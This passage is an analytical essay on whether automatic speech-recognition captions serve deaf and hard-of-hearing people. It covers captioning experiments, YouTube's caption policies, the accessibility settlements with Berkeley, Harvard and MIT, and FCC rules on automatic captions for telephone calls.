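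Most of Harrenstien's colleagues were very worried about the quality of the first captions. An early version of the software could not even recognise the word "YouTube". Harrenstien, a likely user, repeatedly told them that even the most inaccurate captions would be welcome. Live television captions could be atrocious too, Harrenstien told Scientific American, but a viewer who knew the context and was good at puns and homonyms had a chance of working out what was going on, which was "a lot better than nothing". This argument compares poor captions with the realistic alternative, which is no captions, but it assumes a reader with excellent English. Arielle Schacter, a hard-of-hearing 17-year-old in New York, told the same magazine that the captions made many clips accessible but were often wrong, and sometimes just nonsense or strings of letters and numbers.

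### An experiment that included a video without captions

Brent Shiver, who has been deaf since age two, set out to test whether automatic captions helped. Shiver first interviewed 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people over video phone. Most were personal contacts from Deaf gatherings, and 19 were profoundly deaf. Seventeen had some experience with Google's automatic captions. Twelve complained of errors, four called the captions useless or too hard to follow, three considered them a good start, and two said they were better than no captions.

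All 20 interviewees said that when a video had no captions, they would read a related article or text if they could find one, and half of them searched online for it. Three would ask an interpreter or a hearing person to help. So for news, the material they most wanted, the realistic alternative to a captioned video was often a written story. A deaf reader may learn more from a good article than from captions with every fifth word wrong, but Shiver's experiment did not compare the two.

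For the experiment, 95 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched four news clips online. Shiver wanted stories that nobody had seen before, so the scripts came from reading tests for American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old). One news reader sat in front of a plain background and read all four in a neutral voice. Shiver then removed the sound so that hard-of-hearing participants could not use their remaining hearing. Participants could replay each clip while answering multiple-choice questions about it.

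The automatic captions came from Microsoft's speech software, not YouTube's. In one clip, Shiver coloured the words by the software's confidence in them, using white for certain words and darker shades for doubtful ones. Another clip had plain automatic captions, a third had no captions, and the last had manual captions with every word correct.

| Story | Captions | Word error rate | Questions answered correctly | People who found it easiest to understand |
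|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear sightings | Automatic, coloured by confidence | 20% | 71% | 19 |
| Eagles | Automatic, plain | 12% | 69% | 44 |
| Mushrooms | None | – | 56% | 0 |
| Antarctica | Manual | 0% | 62% | 32 |

Participants scored significantly higher on both automatically captioned clips than on the uncaptioned one. Scores with manual captions did not differ significantly from scores with automatic captions or with no captions. Afterwards, 85 of the 95 participants said they would rather watch a video with automatic captions than one without.

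Scores were slightly higher with automatic captions than with human ones, but this doesn't establish that automatic captions are as good. The same quiz also failed to show that error-free captions help deaf people understand a silent video of somebody talking. It is very hard to believe that they don't help, which suggests that something other than the captions affected the scores.

The most serious problem is that each kind of caption appeared with only one story. The eagle questions may have been easier than the Antarctica questions, and no statistical test on these data can separate the difficulty of a story from the effect of its captions. Shiver tried to match the stories for reading level, but their lengths still ranged from 389 to 686 words. A better design would have split the participants into four groups of about 24 people and rotated the captions, so that every story appeared once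 with each kind. The differences in difficulty between stories would then have balanced out.

The manual captions also had two disadvantages. Shiver always showed them last, while varying the order of the other three, so that viewers would have had practice and the score would mark the best anyone could expect. But by then viewers may also have been tired and hurried through the last questions. The manual captions also had no punctuation or capital letters, unlike the automatic ones, and several participants complained that this made them hard to read. The captions meant as a professional benchmark were therefore well below professional quality.

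The 56% score for the uncaptioned clip is also odd, because participants could answer two of its four questions from common knowledge, for example that some mushrooms are poisonous. Someone who got those two right and guessed the other two from four options each would average (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4, or about 63%, without watching the clip. So participants quite possibly learned almost nothing from the video. The two common-knowledge questions probably make the benefit of captions look smaller than it was. However, participants may also have known something about bears and eagles, and Shiver did not give the questions to a group who had seen none of the clips. The difference of 13 to 15 percentage points between automatic captions and none is therefore a poor estimate of how much the captions helped.

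These problems do not much weaken the case that automatic captions are better than nothing, because it does not depend only on the quiz. Eighty of the 95 people called the uncaptioned clip the hardest to understand, and nobody called it the easiest. After seeing both, 85 people said they generally preferred automatic captions to none, and that preference did not depend on whether mushrooms are an easier topic than eagles. Fairly accurate text was also very likely to help with a silent clip of a person sitting still and talking. The benefit could be smaller for a cooking video or a football match, where a deaf viewer can learn much more from the picture alone.

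Preferences are much weaker evidence that automatic captions match human ones. When participants were asked whether they had confidence in the captions' accuracy, their median answer was "neutral" for error-free captions and for those with 12% and 20% of words wrong. Without sound, they had little to check the text against. The quiz also could not show whether wrong answers came from false beliefs or bad guesses.

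The participants were also unusually strong readers. Eighty-six of the 95 had at least a four-year degree, and the material was written for young teenagers. Deaf people who find English hard might get less from captions of any kind, and might be worse at spotting and repairing errors. The speech was also easier to caption than usual, because one person read a script clearly in a quiet room. YouTube's software had to handle music, background noise and cheap microphones.

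Shiver's conclusion about the comparison with human captions was a cautious "maybe", because of the missing punctuation. The later paper, *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia* (Shiver and Wolfe, 2015), concludes only that captions make online video more accessible to deaf people, even when software generates them. Sixty-eight people disagreed that the colours helped with the story, but 73 said they would want colours to mark likely errors in automatic captions. Participants may have liked the idea but disliked this version of it.

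Shiver knew of no earlier controlled experiment on whether captions made internet video more accessible to deaf people. The dissertation describes a 2006 study by Munteanu and colleagues, who gave 48 hearing people 12 minutes to answer questions about a 38-minute webcast. Each person worked under all four conditions: with a perfect transcript, with 25% of words wrong, with 45% wrong and with no transcript. Transcripts with 25% of words wrong were better than no transcript, but those with 45% wrong were not, which shows that automatic text can be too inaccurate to help. These people could hear the webcast and used the text mainly to find the right place in it. The cut-off could be quite different for deaf viewers, who have less to lose from a bad transcript but can't use the sound to correct it.

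### Campaigns against "craptions"

Deaf people publicly made complaints like those of Shiver's interviewees. In 2014 Michael Lockrey, who wrote as TheDeafCaptioner, launched nomorecraptions.com, named after "craptions", a campaigners' word for bad captions. Data Horde explains that people could use the site to caption any YouTube video without the owner's permission, but only for their own use. The site later let them import YouTube's automatic captions. In 2016 the deaf YouTuber Rikki Poynter started a campaign with the hashtag #NoMoreCraptions. In Hearing Like Me's *Deaf YouTuber begins campaign for better captions #NoMoreCraptions* (2016), a profoundly deaf teenager wrote about wanting to watch YouTube like other teenagers but getting confusing transcripts.

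All of this is consistent with Shiver's participants preferring automatic captions to none. The campaigners were mostly comparing automatic captions with what a creator could reasonably have provided, which for a popular channel was often much better.

Viewers sometimes captioned other people's videos. Through YouTube's Community Contributions feature, anyone could write captions or translations for a video and send them to its creator for approval. YouTube said that 900,000 people had contributed translations, according to Gutelle (2017). One of them, Tee Ponsukcharoen, reportedly spent ten hours a week captioning and had translated 2,500 videos.

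YouTube closed its community captions feature on 28 September 2020. Tubefilter's *YouTube To Shutter Community Captions Feature* (2020) reports that fewer than one in 100,000 channels had published viewers' captions in the previous month, and that both creators and viewers had reported spam and abuse. The British Deaf Association and the charity Action on Hearing Loss urged YouTube to talk to deaf people about the decision, according to the BBC's *#DontRemoveYoutubeCCs*. More than half a million people signed a petition to bring the feature back. The campaigner Liam O'Dell argued that YouTube had never promoted it and did not notify creators when a viewer sent them captions, according to Science Times' *YouTube Deactivates Community Contributions Feature Day After International Week of the Deaf* (2020).

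YouTube's figure probably understates what viewers lost. It counts a channel with ten million viewers the same as one with ten, and it covers a single month. The Internet Archive's *YouTube Community Contributions* (2020) holds contributions data for 406,394 videos from a scan of more than 50 million, or about 0.8%. That overestimates the share with volunteer captions, since it includes drafts, translated titles and material from the creators themselves. By either measure, volunteers had captioned only a small part of YouTube, and nearly all the rest would have had no captions without automatic ones.

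For viewers of channels with volunteers, however, the realistic alternative had been captions written by a person who cared about the video. YouTube told users they could still rely on creators' own captions, automatic captions and outside services, according to the deaf news site The Limping Chicken (2020). By October 2020 automatic captions may well have been better than nothing for these viewers, but only because YouTube had just removed the better option, volunteer captioning.

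YouTube offered some replacements. It launched a new English speech recognition model, which it said had "drastically decreased word error rates", and extended a free offer from the subtitling service Amara from six months to twelve for eligible creators (Tubefilter, *YouTube Revamps Auto-Generated Captions, Creator Subtitle Tools As It Nixes Community Contributions*, 2020). It also promised that in 2021 creators would be able to give trusted helpers access to their captions. That role, called Subtitle Editor, arrived in 2022 (Chrome Unboxed, 2022). It avoids most of the spam, but viewers can no longer submit captions unless the creator invites them first.

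### YouTube's automatic captions in 2026

YouTube's software captioned 10 languages in 2012 and 14 in 2022, according to Pratt Institute (2022), and YouTube's help page *Use automatic captioning* now lists 67, including Amharic, Lao and Zulu. In English, the captions can also show shouting in capitals and mark sighs, gasps and background noises, which earlier automatic captions left out. Live streams get automatic captions in English only, and YouTube is still extending them to channels with more than 1,000 subscribers.

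Some videos still get no automatic captions, for instance because the sound is poor, the video is too long or people talk over each other. Unless the creator changes the setting, YouTube also replaces caption words that might be offensive with a blank in brackets. It does this so that a recognition error does not attribute an obscenity to someone who didn't say it, but when a speaker really does swear, deaf viewers see a blank where hearing viewers hear the word.

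Accuracy is harder to measure in general because it depends on the video. Kuhn and colleagues list a 2017 study by Tatman and Kasten in which Google's captions had an error rate of 31%. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested YouTube's captions on one-minute extracts from four Indian TED talks and found average error rates of 18% to 19%, with individual results from 11% to 28%. They had used AI to replace the speakers' voices with clean recordings in Indian and American accents, so noise did not cause the errors. The two studies used different speech, and four short extracts are a small sample, so the figures do not show how much YouTube has improved. But the 2026 rates are close to the 17% that AppTek's captions averaged on American television, and well above the range in which the German viewers found captions easy to understand.

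YouTube tells creators to add professional captions first, and to check automatic captions and fix mistakes, but it publishes the automatic ones without waiting for anyone to check them. Many YouTubers never add their own captions, according to the BBC, and Berke and colleagues note that no US law requires captions on all online video. Creators who do add captions depend on the platform's tools. In January 2026, YouTube disabled an advanced format for custom captions without warning while it fixed a bug (Whitwam, 2026, *Google temporarily disabled YouTube's advanced captions without warning*).

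TikTok creators got into the habit of captioning their videos without any rule requiring it. The app introduced automatic captions in April 2021, but many creators put stylised text into the picture, according to McDonnell (2024). Viewers cannot turn this text off, and it has become part of how the videos look. For a deaf viewer of these videos, the realistic alternative to automatic captions is the creator's own text, which may be better or may leave things out.

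Creators have a selfish reason to check automatic captions, since errors can make viewers think less of them. Kadoma and colleagues showed 207 Americans the TED extracts with the sound on, once with accurate captions and once with real errors from Google Meet, which had the highest average error rate of the seven services tested. One speaker's "corporate job" became a "pocket job". On a five-point scale, viewers rated the speakers at about 3.9 with accurate captions and 3.5 with faulty ones, and the content of the talks at about 4.2 and 3.8. The drop was about the same for both accents, but speakers whose accents cause more caption errors would experience it more often. The experiment didn't test the talks without captions, so it can't show whether speakers would be rated higher if they turned bad captions off. If they would, their interests would conflict with those of deaf viewers, who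 may need those captions to follow the talk.

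## The Berkeley lectures withdrawn after a finding on captions

From 2006 to 2015, the University of California, Berkeley, posted recorded lectures online, free for anyone to watch. Few seem to have had captions written by a person. But as a public university, Berkeley has duties to deaf viewers under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA).

The National Association of the Deaf (NAD), a civil rights organisation, asked Berkeley to make the recordings accessible. When the university failed to, the NAD complained to the federal government in April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint Pursuant to the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2022). The department began investigating that October and sent Berkeley its conclusions in August 2016.

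### What the department found

The letter, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Findings and Conclusions Based on its Investigation* (2016), reports that investigators could identify 543 videos on Berkeley's YouTube channel. Of these, 75 (14%) had manual captions. Many of the others had YouTube's automatic captions, which the department called "inaccurate and incomplete". None of the lectures it checked on iTunes U, Apple's service for university recordings, had captions. Stacy Nowak, a deaf professor at Gallaudet, wanted to use a Berkeley journalism course in class but could not.

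The 543 videos must have been a small part of the collection. Berkeley reported about 13,800 hours of video on YouTube, and 543 videos would have had to average about 25 hours each to reach that total. The share with manual captions may therefore have been quite different in the rest.

The department gave no error rate for the automatic captions and did not test how much deaf viewers understood with them. Charlotte Lanvers, one of its lawyers on the case, later described the captions of that time as largely incomprehensible (Kim and Lanvers, in *Overview of United States' Consent Decree with UC Berkeley*). In one welcome video, a student said she went to "Cal", the university's nickname, and the captions read "cow". In a 2017 study, Google's captions got 31% of words wrong, well above the error rates in Shiver's experiment. Some of Berkeley's captions may therefore have been little better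 than none, but nobody measured how many.

### Why the law does not ask whether captions beat nothing

Besides effective communication, the ADA's regulations require a public university to provide aids such as captions where disabled people need them for an equal opportunity to benefit from its services. Both requirements compare a deaf viewer with a hearing viewer of the same lecture, so even a large gain over no captions is not enough if the deaf viewer still gets much less. (Phone captioning has a separate legal standard.)

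The university has a defence if it can show that captioning would fundamentally alter the service or impose "undue financial and administrative burdens". The head of the institution, or someone the head appoints, must consider all the resources available for funding and running the service and give written reasons (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). In 2016 the department concluded that Berkeley had not established this defence.

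A university that successfully argues undue burden must still provide as much access as it can. The later settlement requires Berkeley, in that case, to give disabled people access to the substance of the content "to the maximum extent possible". This standard comes close to comparing automatic captions with the realistic alternative. If human captions for an enormous archive really were an undue burden, good automatic captions might be the most a university could provide. But the university must first prove the burden, and showing that automatic captions are useful does not prove it.

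### What captions would have cost

The 13,800 hours on YouTube in December 2015 consisted of roughly 9,600 hours of course recordings and 4,200 hours of everything else, or 828,000 minutes in all. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, gives a captioning price of $1 per minute in WebAIM's *UC Berkeley Decision Results in Universal Inaccessibility*. At that price, captioning everything would have cost about $828,000:

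(9,600 + 4,200) hours × 60 minutes × $1 = $828,000

The total would be $1.24 million at the $1.50 per minute listed on the University of Minnesota's price page, and $2.07 million at 3Play Media's current list price of $2.50. If 14% of the hours already had manual captions, the lowest estimate would fall to about $714,000, or $238,000 a year over three years.

Full compliance would have cost more. Berkeley also had 18,225 hours of audio on iTunes U, and transcribing it at $1 per minute would have cost $1.09 million. The total would have been lower if many of these files were soundtracks of videos it was captioning anyway. The department's findings also covered people who are blind or cannot use a mouse. For blind viewers, somebody has to describe what the lecturer draws on the board or points to on a slide, which could take longer than captioning for a mathematics lecture.

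WebAIM, which strongly criticised Berkeley, accepted that the university's financial crisis was a significant constraint. But in 2022, according to CBS News' *UC Berkeley responds to DOJ's proposed consent decree regarding ADA violations*, Berkeley spent $2 million on a three-year project to make 200 of its busiest websites accessible. Captioning the YouTube collection would have cost about the same or less.

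### The withdrawal

On 6 March 2017 Berkeley announced that it would restrict public access to more than 20,000 recordings, according to the law firm AALRR's *Publicly Accessible Online Content May Require Closed Captioning*. From 15 March it would suspend the course recordings on iTunes U and start moving the YouTube lectures to a channel that required a university login (Ravipati, *UC Berkeley to Restrict Access to Course Capture Videos, Audio Lectures*). Students and staff could still watch the lectures.

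The login made the university's duty much easier to manage. Anybody might watch a public channel, but a university can find out which of its own students need captions and provide them. Under UC Berkeley's guidance for one of its engineering programmes, lecturers may post an uncaptioned video to a class if no student in it has a formal accommodation that requires captions. Automatic captions do not count as acceptable captioning under the same guidance.

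Cathy Koshland, the vice chancellor for undergraduate education, said the move addressed the department's demand for higher accessibility standards. She also cited the age of the recordings, which were three to ten years old, and the "very limited use" of many of them. She said the university wanted to concentrate on new public material that would be accessible from the start, and to protect lecturers from "pirates" who had reused recordings for profit without consent.

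### A strict standard or a choice by the university

On one reading, the government insisted on such a high standard that everyone outside the university lost a free resource. Hearing viewers lost the lectures without deaf viewers gaining captions, and deaf people who had managed with the automatic captions or learned something from the slides were worse off too. Philosophers call this "levelling down", making people equal by taking something away from those who have more. In the talk she gave with her colleague Christine Kim, Lanvers said removal was "not an outcome that we wanted" but accepted that Berkeley had acted partly because of the department's findings.

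Critics of the university argue that it could have avoided withdrawing the lectures. The letter called for procedures to make the content accessible and for compensation to the people affected, and it invited Berkeley to negotiate. It did not order Berkeley to remove anything. WebAIM pointed out that captioning requirements were older than the lectures, that other University of California campuses had long had captioning programmes, and that Berkeley had settled a lawsuit over access for hearing-impaired students in 2002. WebAIM thought the university could have captioned the videos in stages and asked donors to sponsor their favourites. Berkeley's own accessibility policy had applied since September 2013, but the department found that the university did not routinely caption its recordings on YouTube or iTunes U.

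The timing gives the critics some support, because Berkeley moved to restrict new recordings before it knew what the department would conclude. In May 2015, more than a year before the letter, it told the department that it would limit new recordings to enrolled students from that autumn for "budget reasons". But the investigation had been going on since October 2014, and the expected cost of captions may have been among those reasons.

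The first reading is right about the consequences, but the second explains the decision better, since Berkeley had other reasons to withdraw the lectures and had not tried a gradual plan. The department could have made such a plan easier to choose by offering a timetable and a way to put popular lectures first. Its letter included neither, though the department gave Berkeley both six years later.

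### How Harvard and MIT settled

The NAD had also sued Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015 over online videos with inaccurate captions or none. Both universities asked the court to dismiss the cases, but in 2019 a judge ruled that civil rights law covered content they produced and posted themselves, as Claims Journal (2020) reports. The universities then settled without admitting liability.

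The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Consent Decree* (2020) for MIT requires captions as accurate as those of "a vendor captioning service such as 3PlayMedia", and the court's *Consent Decree* (2020) for Harvard has almost identical wording. Both settlements therefore use professional captioning as the benchmark, but they apply it to old and new videos in different ways.

| | MIT | Harvard |
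|---|---|---|
| New videos | Captions when posted | Captions required |
| Videos from 2019 | Within one year | Within two years |
| Older videos | Within 7 business days of a request, or removal | Within 5 business days of a request |

Captioning on request let the universities keep their archives public without paying to caption lectures that no deaf person wanted to see. But it is not equal access, because a deaf person has to guess which lecture is worth a week's wait, while a hearing person can sample ten in an evening before choosing one. At MIT, a request could also lead to the video's removal, although both universities promised to make a good-faith effort to caption a video first.

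The lawsuits were also expensive. MIT agreed not to oppose a claim of up to $1.05 million for the other side's legal fees, and Harvard agreed not to oppose one of up to $1.575 million. Either amount would have paid for captioning Berkeley's whole YouTube collection at $1 per minute.

### Berkeley's settlement and what followed

When the department looked again in 2021, it found more than 25,000 videos on at least 93 Berkeley YouTube channels, and over 20,000 of them had automatic captions or no captions. The department sued in November 2022 and on the same day filed an agreed settlement, which a judge approved on 2 December. Berkeley disputed the findings and said it had invested substantially in accessibility.

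The U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Decree Between the United States and the Regents* (2022) gave Berkeley nine months to make its online courses and new recordings accessible, eighteen months for its websites, and until 2 December 2025 to deal with older recordings. On YouTube, these older recordings included videos with at least 750 views and those from the previous two years. Viewers could ask for captions on the rest, and Berkeley had to try in good faith to add them instead of removing the video. Kim and Lanvers thought the deadlines covered more than 16,000 YouTube videos.

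Two exceptions reduced the cost. Berkeley did not have to add audio description on YouTube, which did not support it, or correct poor colour contrast in old recordings. The lawyer Vu (2022) thought the department had allowed extra time for old recordings because the cost of captioning thousands of them might lead Berkeley to remove them. The settlement applied only to public content, so it did not require Berkeley to restore public access to the lectures it had put behind a login.

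University staff objected to spending money on videos that hardly anyone watched. Lanvers understood the complaint but answered that "the obligation is the obligation". She also admitted that the rule makes all content more expensive to publish, and hoped universities would respond by making better videos.

By November 2026, Berkeley's accessibility staff were presenting the work at a conference. Ellis and Harrison, in *UC Berkeley Multi-Channel Network*, describe software that scanned every known Berkeley channel for videos without proper captions. Staff then sent those videos to outside captioning companies and added the finished captions themselves, so individual departments did not have to. Ellis and Harrison credit this process with getting Berkeley's videos accurately captioned, but their summary gives no totals, costs or audit results. If they are right, the university got its videos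 accurately captioned in three years, which it had not managed in the six years after the 2016 letter.

### Equal access as a right

Adam Jarashow, a deaf teacher in Fremont, California, told the department that he felt like "less of a human being" when he was shut out of content that hearing people could use. This suggests an objection to judging captions against the realistic alternative. If equal access is a right, a university that provides less wrongs deaf people, even if its captions help them a great deal.

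Other deaf teachers at the same school doubted that the captions helped even in practice. Andrew Phillips pointed out that writing "Iraq" for "Iran" can change the meaning of a sentence. Michael Sidansky, who teaches English, wanted videos that showed students correct grammar, and captions without punctuation set a bad example. For these teachers, the realistic alternative was a different video with accurate captions, although Phillips found it frustrating to spend time looking for one.

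Someone who favours the comparison can accept this right and agree that Berkeley had not met its duty. But the right does not settle what should happen to a lecture after an investigator finds a violation and before a captioner gets to it. If the automatic captions help some deaf viewers and seldom mislead them, leaving the lecture up is better for those viewers than hiding it. A right to equal treatment also does not keep lectures available, because a university can treat everyone equally by withdrawing them.

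This reply is convincing only if there is a deadline. Without one, "leave the automatic captions up for now" can easily become permanent, as De Meulder fears. Five years after the department's letter, most of Berkeley's public videos still had nothing better than automatic captions. The 2022 settlement kept the professional benchmark as the goal, set dates for reaching it and discouraged removal in the meantime. It protected deaf viewers better than either the letter or the withdrawal.

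### The federal web rule and its delay

In April 2024 the department extended a similar approach to state and local governments, including public universities. Its rule requires their websites and apps to meet version 2.1, level AA, of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard whose requirements include captions for video. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had another year.

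Four days before the first deadline, the department postponed both by about a year, to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. It said it had "overestimated the capabilities (whether staffing or technology)" of the institutions. University and school associations had complained about the cost and staff shortages. Disability groups had opposed any delay, arguing that the rule was already a compromise after fourteen years of discussion and that institutions could still claim undue burden.

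The department also said that generative AI could not yet reliably fix inaccessible content at scale. This is weak evidence about captions, because the rule covers every kind of web content and the concern the department cited from a member of Congress was about science and mathematics materials. Kim and Lanvers had said in their talk that captions were becoming easier and much cheaper. The department estimated that the delay would save $2.775 billion over ten years, but it could not quantify what disabled people would lose by waiting.

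Some institutions had planned to respond to the original deadline much as Berkeley had to the letter, by withdrawing videos. The University of California's agriculture and natural resources division said it would make non-compliant YouTube videos private until they met the standard (UC ANR's *Publishing Accessible Videos*). The University of Utah warned that it would remove non-compliant videos from its media site (*Video Captioning & Accessibility*).

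The postponement gives such institutions more time to caption their videos, but it does not suspend their existing duties under the ADA. The NAD's 2014 complaint relied on those duties, ten years before the web rule existed, and a deaf viewer can still bring a similar complaint.

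## Captioned telephone calls, where machines compete with a paid human service

Berkeley could have hired captioners for its lectures but mostly had not. For captioned phone calls in the United States, a public fund was already paying people to produce captions when automatic ones arrived, so the realistic alternative to the software was a human captioner on the same call.

### How the service works and who pays

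Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service (IP CTS) is for people who can speak but have difficulty hearing on the phone. The user talks normally, listens with whatever hearing they have, and reads the other person's words on a special phone, a computer or a smartphone. Users must register with a captioning company. Most are older people, and most use a landline, according to *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the service.

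Until 2020 every captioned call involved a communications assistant working for the captioning company. The assistant usually repeats the other person's words into speech recognition software trained on the assistant's own voice, and has a limited chance to correct the text. One company, InnoCaption, uses stenographers instead.

These assistants cost less than the captioners a university would book. The fund's basic rate for an assisted call in 2026–27 works out to $87 an hour, which has to cover the assistant's pay and the company's other costs. Massachusetts pays at least $108 an hour for CART.

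Phone and internet calling companies fund captioned calls by paying a share of their revenue into the Telecommunications Relay Services (TRS) Fund. The fund also supports services for people who sign, type or have speech disabilities. For the year from July 2026, it needs $1.56 billion, and companies must contribute 2.276% of their revenue from customers towards its internet-based services, according to the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026).

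Congress told the FCC to make relay services available "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner". It defined them as services that let people communicate by phone in a way that is "functionally equivalent" to how people without hearing or speech disabilities use it. Like the effective communication standard, functional equivalence compares disabled people with everyone else. Most disputes about automatic phone captions come from the tension between functional equivalence and the efficiency requirement.

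### The 2018 ruling

The FCC worried about cost before it considered automation. Use of IP CTS grew from 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017, according to the Federal Register's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018). The fund was paying companies $1.95 a minute for a service that cost them $1.23 on average. The FCC also suspected that companies were encouraging people to use captions they did not need. On some phones, users could turn up the volume only if they turned on the captions, so the fund paid for captions even when users only wanted a louder call. The FCC banned this and began cutting the rate, which reached $1.30 in July 2021.

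In the same document, the FCC ruled that captions made entirely by software could qualify for payment. It reasoned that assistants already relied on speech recognition, so a service without them would still do the same job of turning a caller's speech into text. It expected automatic captions to be faster, cheaper and more private, and to keep working when a storm closed a call centre. Companies could still use assistants.

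The ruling settled whether automatic captions were the right kind of service, and the FCC decided separately whether each company's system was good enough. It approved the first fully automatic provider, MachineGenius, in May 2020 (FCC, *MachineGenius Certified Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2020). That December, it approved InnoCaption for an app that lets users choose between software and a human assistant (FCC, 2020).

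Two other companies, ClearCaptions and CaptionCall, said they would start by using software only when all their assistants were busy. Those callers would otherwise have had to wait for an assistant, so automatic captions did not have to be very good to be better than waiting. But ClearCaptions told the FCC that it would use software for a higher percentage of calls as it became more comfortable with the quality. A comparison with waiting could not justify that expansion, because an assistant would have been free to take many of the extra calls.

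### How the traffic and the money moved

Software's share of captioned call minutes rose from about 23% in 2021 to 43.5% in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023, reaching 85% by December 2023.

The 85% figure is poor evidence of what users wanted. The FCC found that users increasingly chose automatic captions when they could, but many had no choice. The share of minutes with an assistant was substantially higher at companies that let users choose than at companies that decided for them. The companies also had a strong financial reason to prefer software, because the fund paid $1.30 a minute either way. In 2023 an automatic minute cost them about $0.60 and an assisted one $1.04, so they made about $0.70 on each automatic minute and $0.26 on each assisted one.

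The FCC considered a separate rate for automatic captions in 2020 but decided it knew too little about their cost (FCC's *Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2020)). It introduced separate rates in 2024, partly to stop overpaying for software and partly so that companies would keep offering assistants. The fund pays a supplement when the assistant earns at least a set wage, $18.38 an hour in 2026–27.

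| Period | Automatic, per minute | Assisted, per minute | Wage supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 until the 2024 plan | $1.30 | $1.30 | None |
| 2024–25 | $1.17 | $1.35 | $0.21 |
| 2025–26 | $1.05 | $1.40 | $0.22 |
| 2026–27 | $0.95 | $1.45 | $0.23 |

At the 2026–27 rates, the fund saves the following amounts when software replaces assistants on a million minutes of calls:

Without the supplement: 1,000,000 × ($1.45 − $0.95) = $500,000

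With the supplement: 1,000,000 × ($1.45 + $0.23 − $0.95) = $730,000

That is a saving of 34% or 43%. If people still made 362 million minutes of captioned calls a year, as in 2017, and software handled 85% of them, the fund would save between $154 million and $225 million a year. The saving goes first to the companies that pay into the fund, and perhaps to their customers through lower bills, with almost none reaching a user who gets worse captions as a result.

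The new rates reduced the incentive to use software but probably did not remove it. Companies expected an automatic minute to cost $0.65 in 2024 and an assisted one $1.32. At those costs, the first new rates would earn them a margin of $0.52 on an automatic minute and $0.03 on an assisted one, or $0.24 with the supplement. Even at a rate of $0.95, an automatic minute would bring in $0.30 more than it cost, if costs had not changed.

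The FCC also worried about the opposite abuse, in which a company adds a poorly trained assistant to a call just to collect the higher rate for assisted calls. It therefore pays that rate only when the assistant works on one call at a time and produces or corrects the captions.

### The accuracy and delay tests

The FCC relied heavily on its National Test Lab, run by MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government. The lab played scripted calls through the automatic systems and through companies that used assistants, then measured word error rate and delay. The results below come from the FCC's 2021 decision to approve ClearCaptions, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services*. The ranges run from the easiest type of call to the hardest.

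| Service tested | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Assistants, average across companies | 8.9–19.5% |
| MachineGenius, automatic | 2.7–8.2% |
| InnoCaption, automatic | 4.2–12.0% |
| ClearCaptions, automatic | 3.5–14.8% |
| Clarity, automatic | 6.3–35.9% |

Three of the four automatic systems had lower error rates than the assistants, in both their best and worst results. The FCC called all four sets of results comparable, but the fourth system, Clarity, got more than a third of the words wrong on its hardest calls, nearly twice the assistants' worst rate. Systems sold as "automatic captions" vary widely in quality, and users can't tell from the label how accurate theirs is.

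The software was also faster. ClearCaptions' typical delay was 2.8 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the type of call, compared with 5.2 to 17.8 seconds for assistants. After 17 seconds of silence, many callers would assume the line had gone dead. CaptionCall's typical delay was 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, according to an FCC decision that Noble quoted on a web standards mailing list.

ClearCaptions ran its own test of 600 calls, playing each of ten scripts 30 times to its software and 30 times to its assistants. The scripts covered personal calls, business calls and automated phone menus, with four accents and with clear sound, static or background noise. The software was more accurate on average for nine of the ten scripts, and the company estimated that a given call had about a 74% chance of being more accurate with software. It designed the scripts to resemble more than 80% of its users' calls, but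 the rest may have been harder.

ClearCaptions also hired a consulting firm, Cositics, to count errors that changed the meaning of a sentence.

| Average number of errors | ClearCaptions software | Assistants, industry average |
|---|---|---|
| Important details missing | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Important details changed | 2.69 | 3.56 |

The software left out and changed fewer details than the assistants did, but its advantage was much larger for missing details. About nine in ten of its serious errors were changed details, compared with two in three for the assistants. A caller who reads "Tuesday" for "Thursday" has no reason to ask the other person to repeat the sentence, as they could if they noticed a gap. So the software's advantage in avoiding harmful misunderstandings was probably smaller than its advantage in overall accuracy.

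These tests are good evidence that the better automatic systems had caught up with ordinary respeaking by 2021, but weaker evidence about the best service a person could provide. Hamilton, another captioning company, told the FCC that an assistant working with speech recognition made 81% fewer errors than software alone, with almost no delay problems (FCC's *Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2022)). Hamilton employs assistants, so it had an interest in that result. But if the result is even roughly right, software should be compared with a person who corrects automatic captions rather than one who repeats every word.

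### Privacy

An assistant hears what a user's doctor, bank or daughter says on the phone, whereas fully automatic captions work without anyone listening. FCC rules forbid assistants from disclosing what they hear or keeping a record of it, but some users may still dislike having a stranger on the line, just as the deaf person in De Meulder's example preferred an app to an interpreter at the doctor's.

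Consumer groups replied that software creates privacy problems of its own, since the captioning company may send the call audio to a separate speech recognition company. They also objected to ClearCaptions' terms of service, which asked users to "waive all privacy laws governing telephone communications and monitoring". The FCC read this clause as permission to process calls for captioning, and said users could not validly waive the FCC's privacy rules as a condition of service. Those rules ban companies and their suppliers from keeping the content of calls after they end. ClearCaptions promised to put the same ban in its contracts.

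Automatic captions therefore have a limited privacy advantage. They remove the person who might overhear something embarrassing, but users still have to trust companies to delete what they promise to delete.

### Accents, noise and emergencies

The Clear2Connect Coalition (2019), which campaigned against the FCC's approach, complained that the early studies did not mimic real calls and that speech recognition might have built-in biases. It later said that MITRE had used ideal laboratory conditions, a small sample and different methods for different technologies, according to Speech Technology's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition*. Recommendations on the FCC's website also included using larger samples and calls of realistic length.

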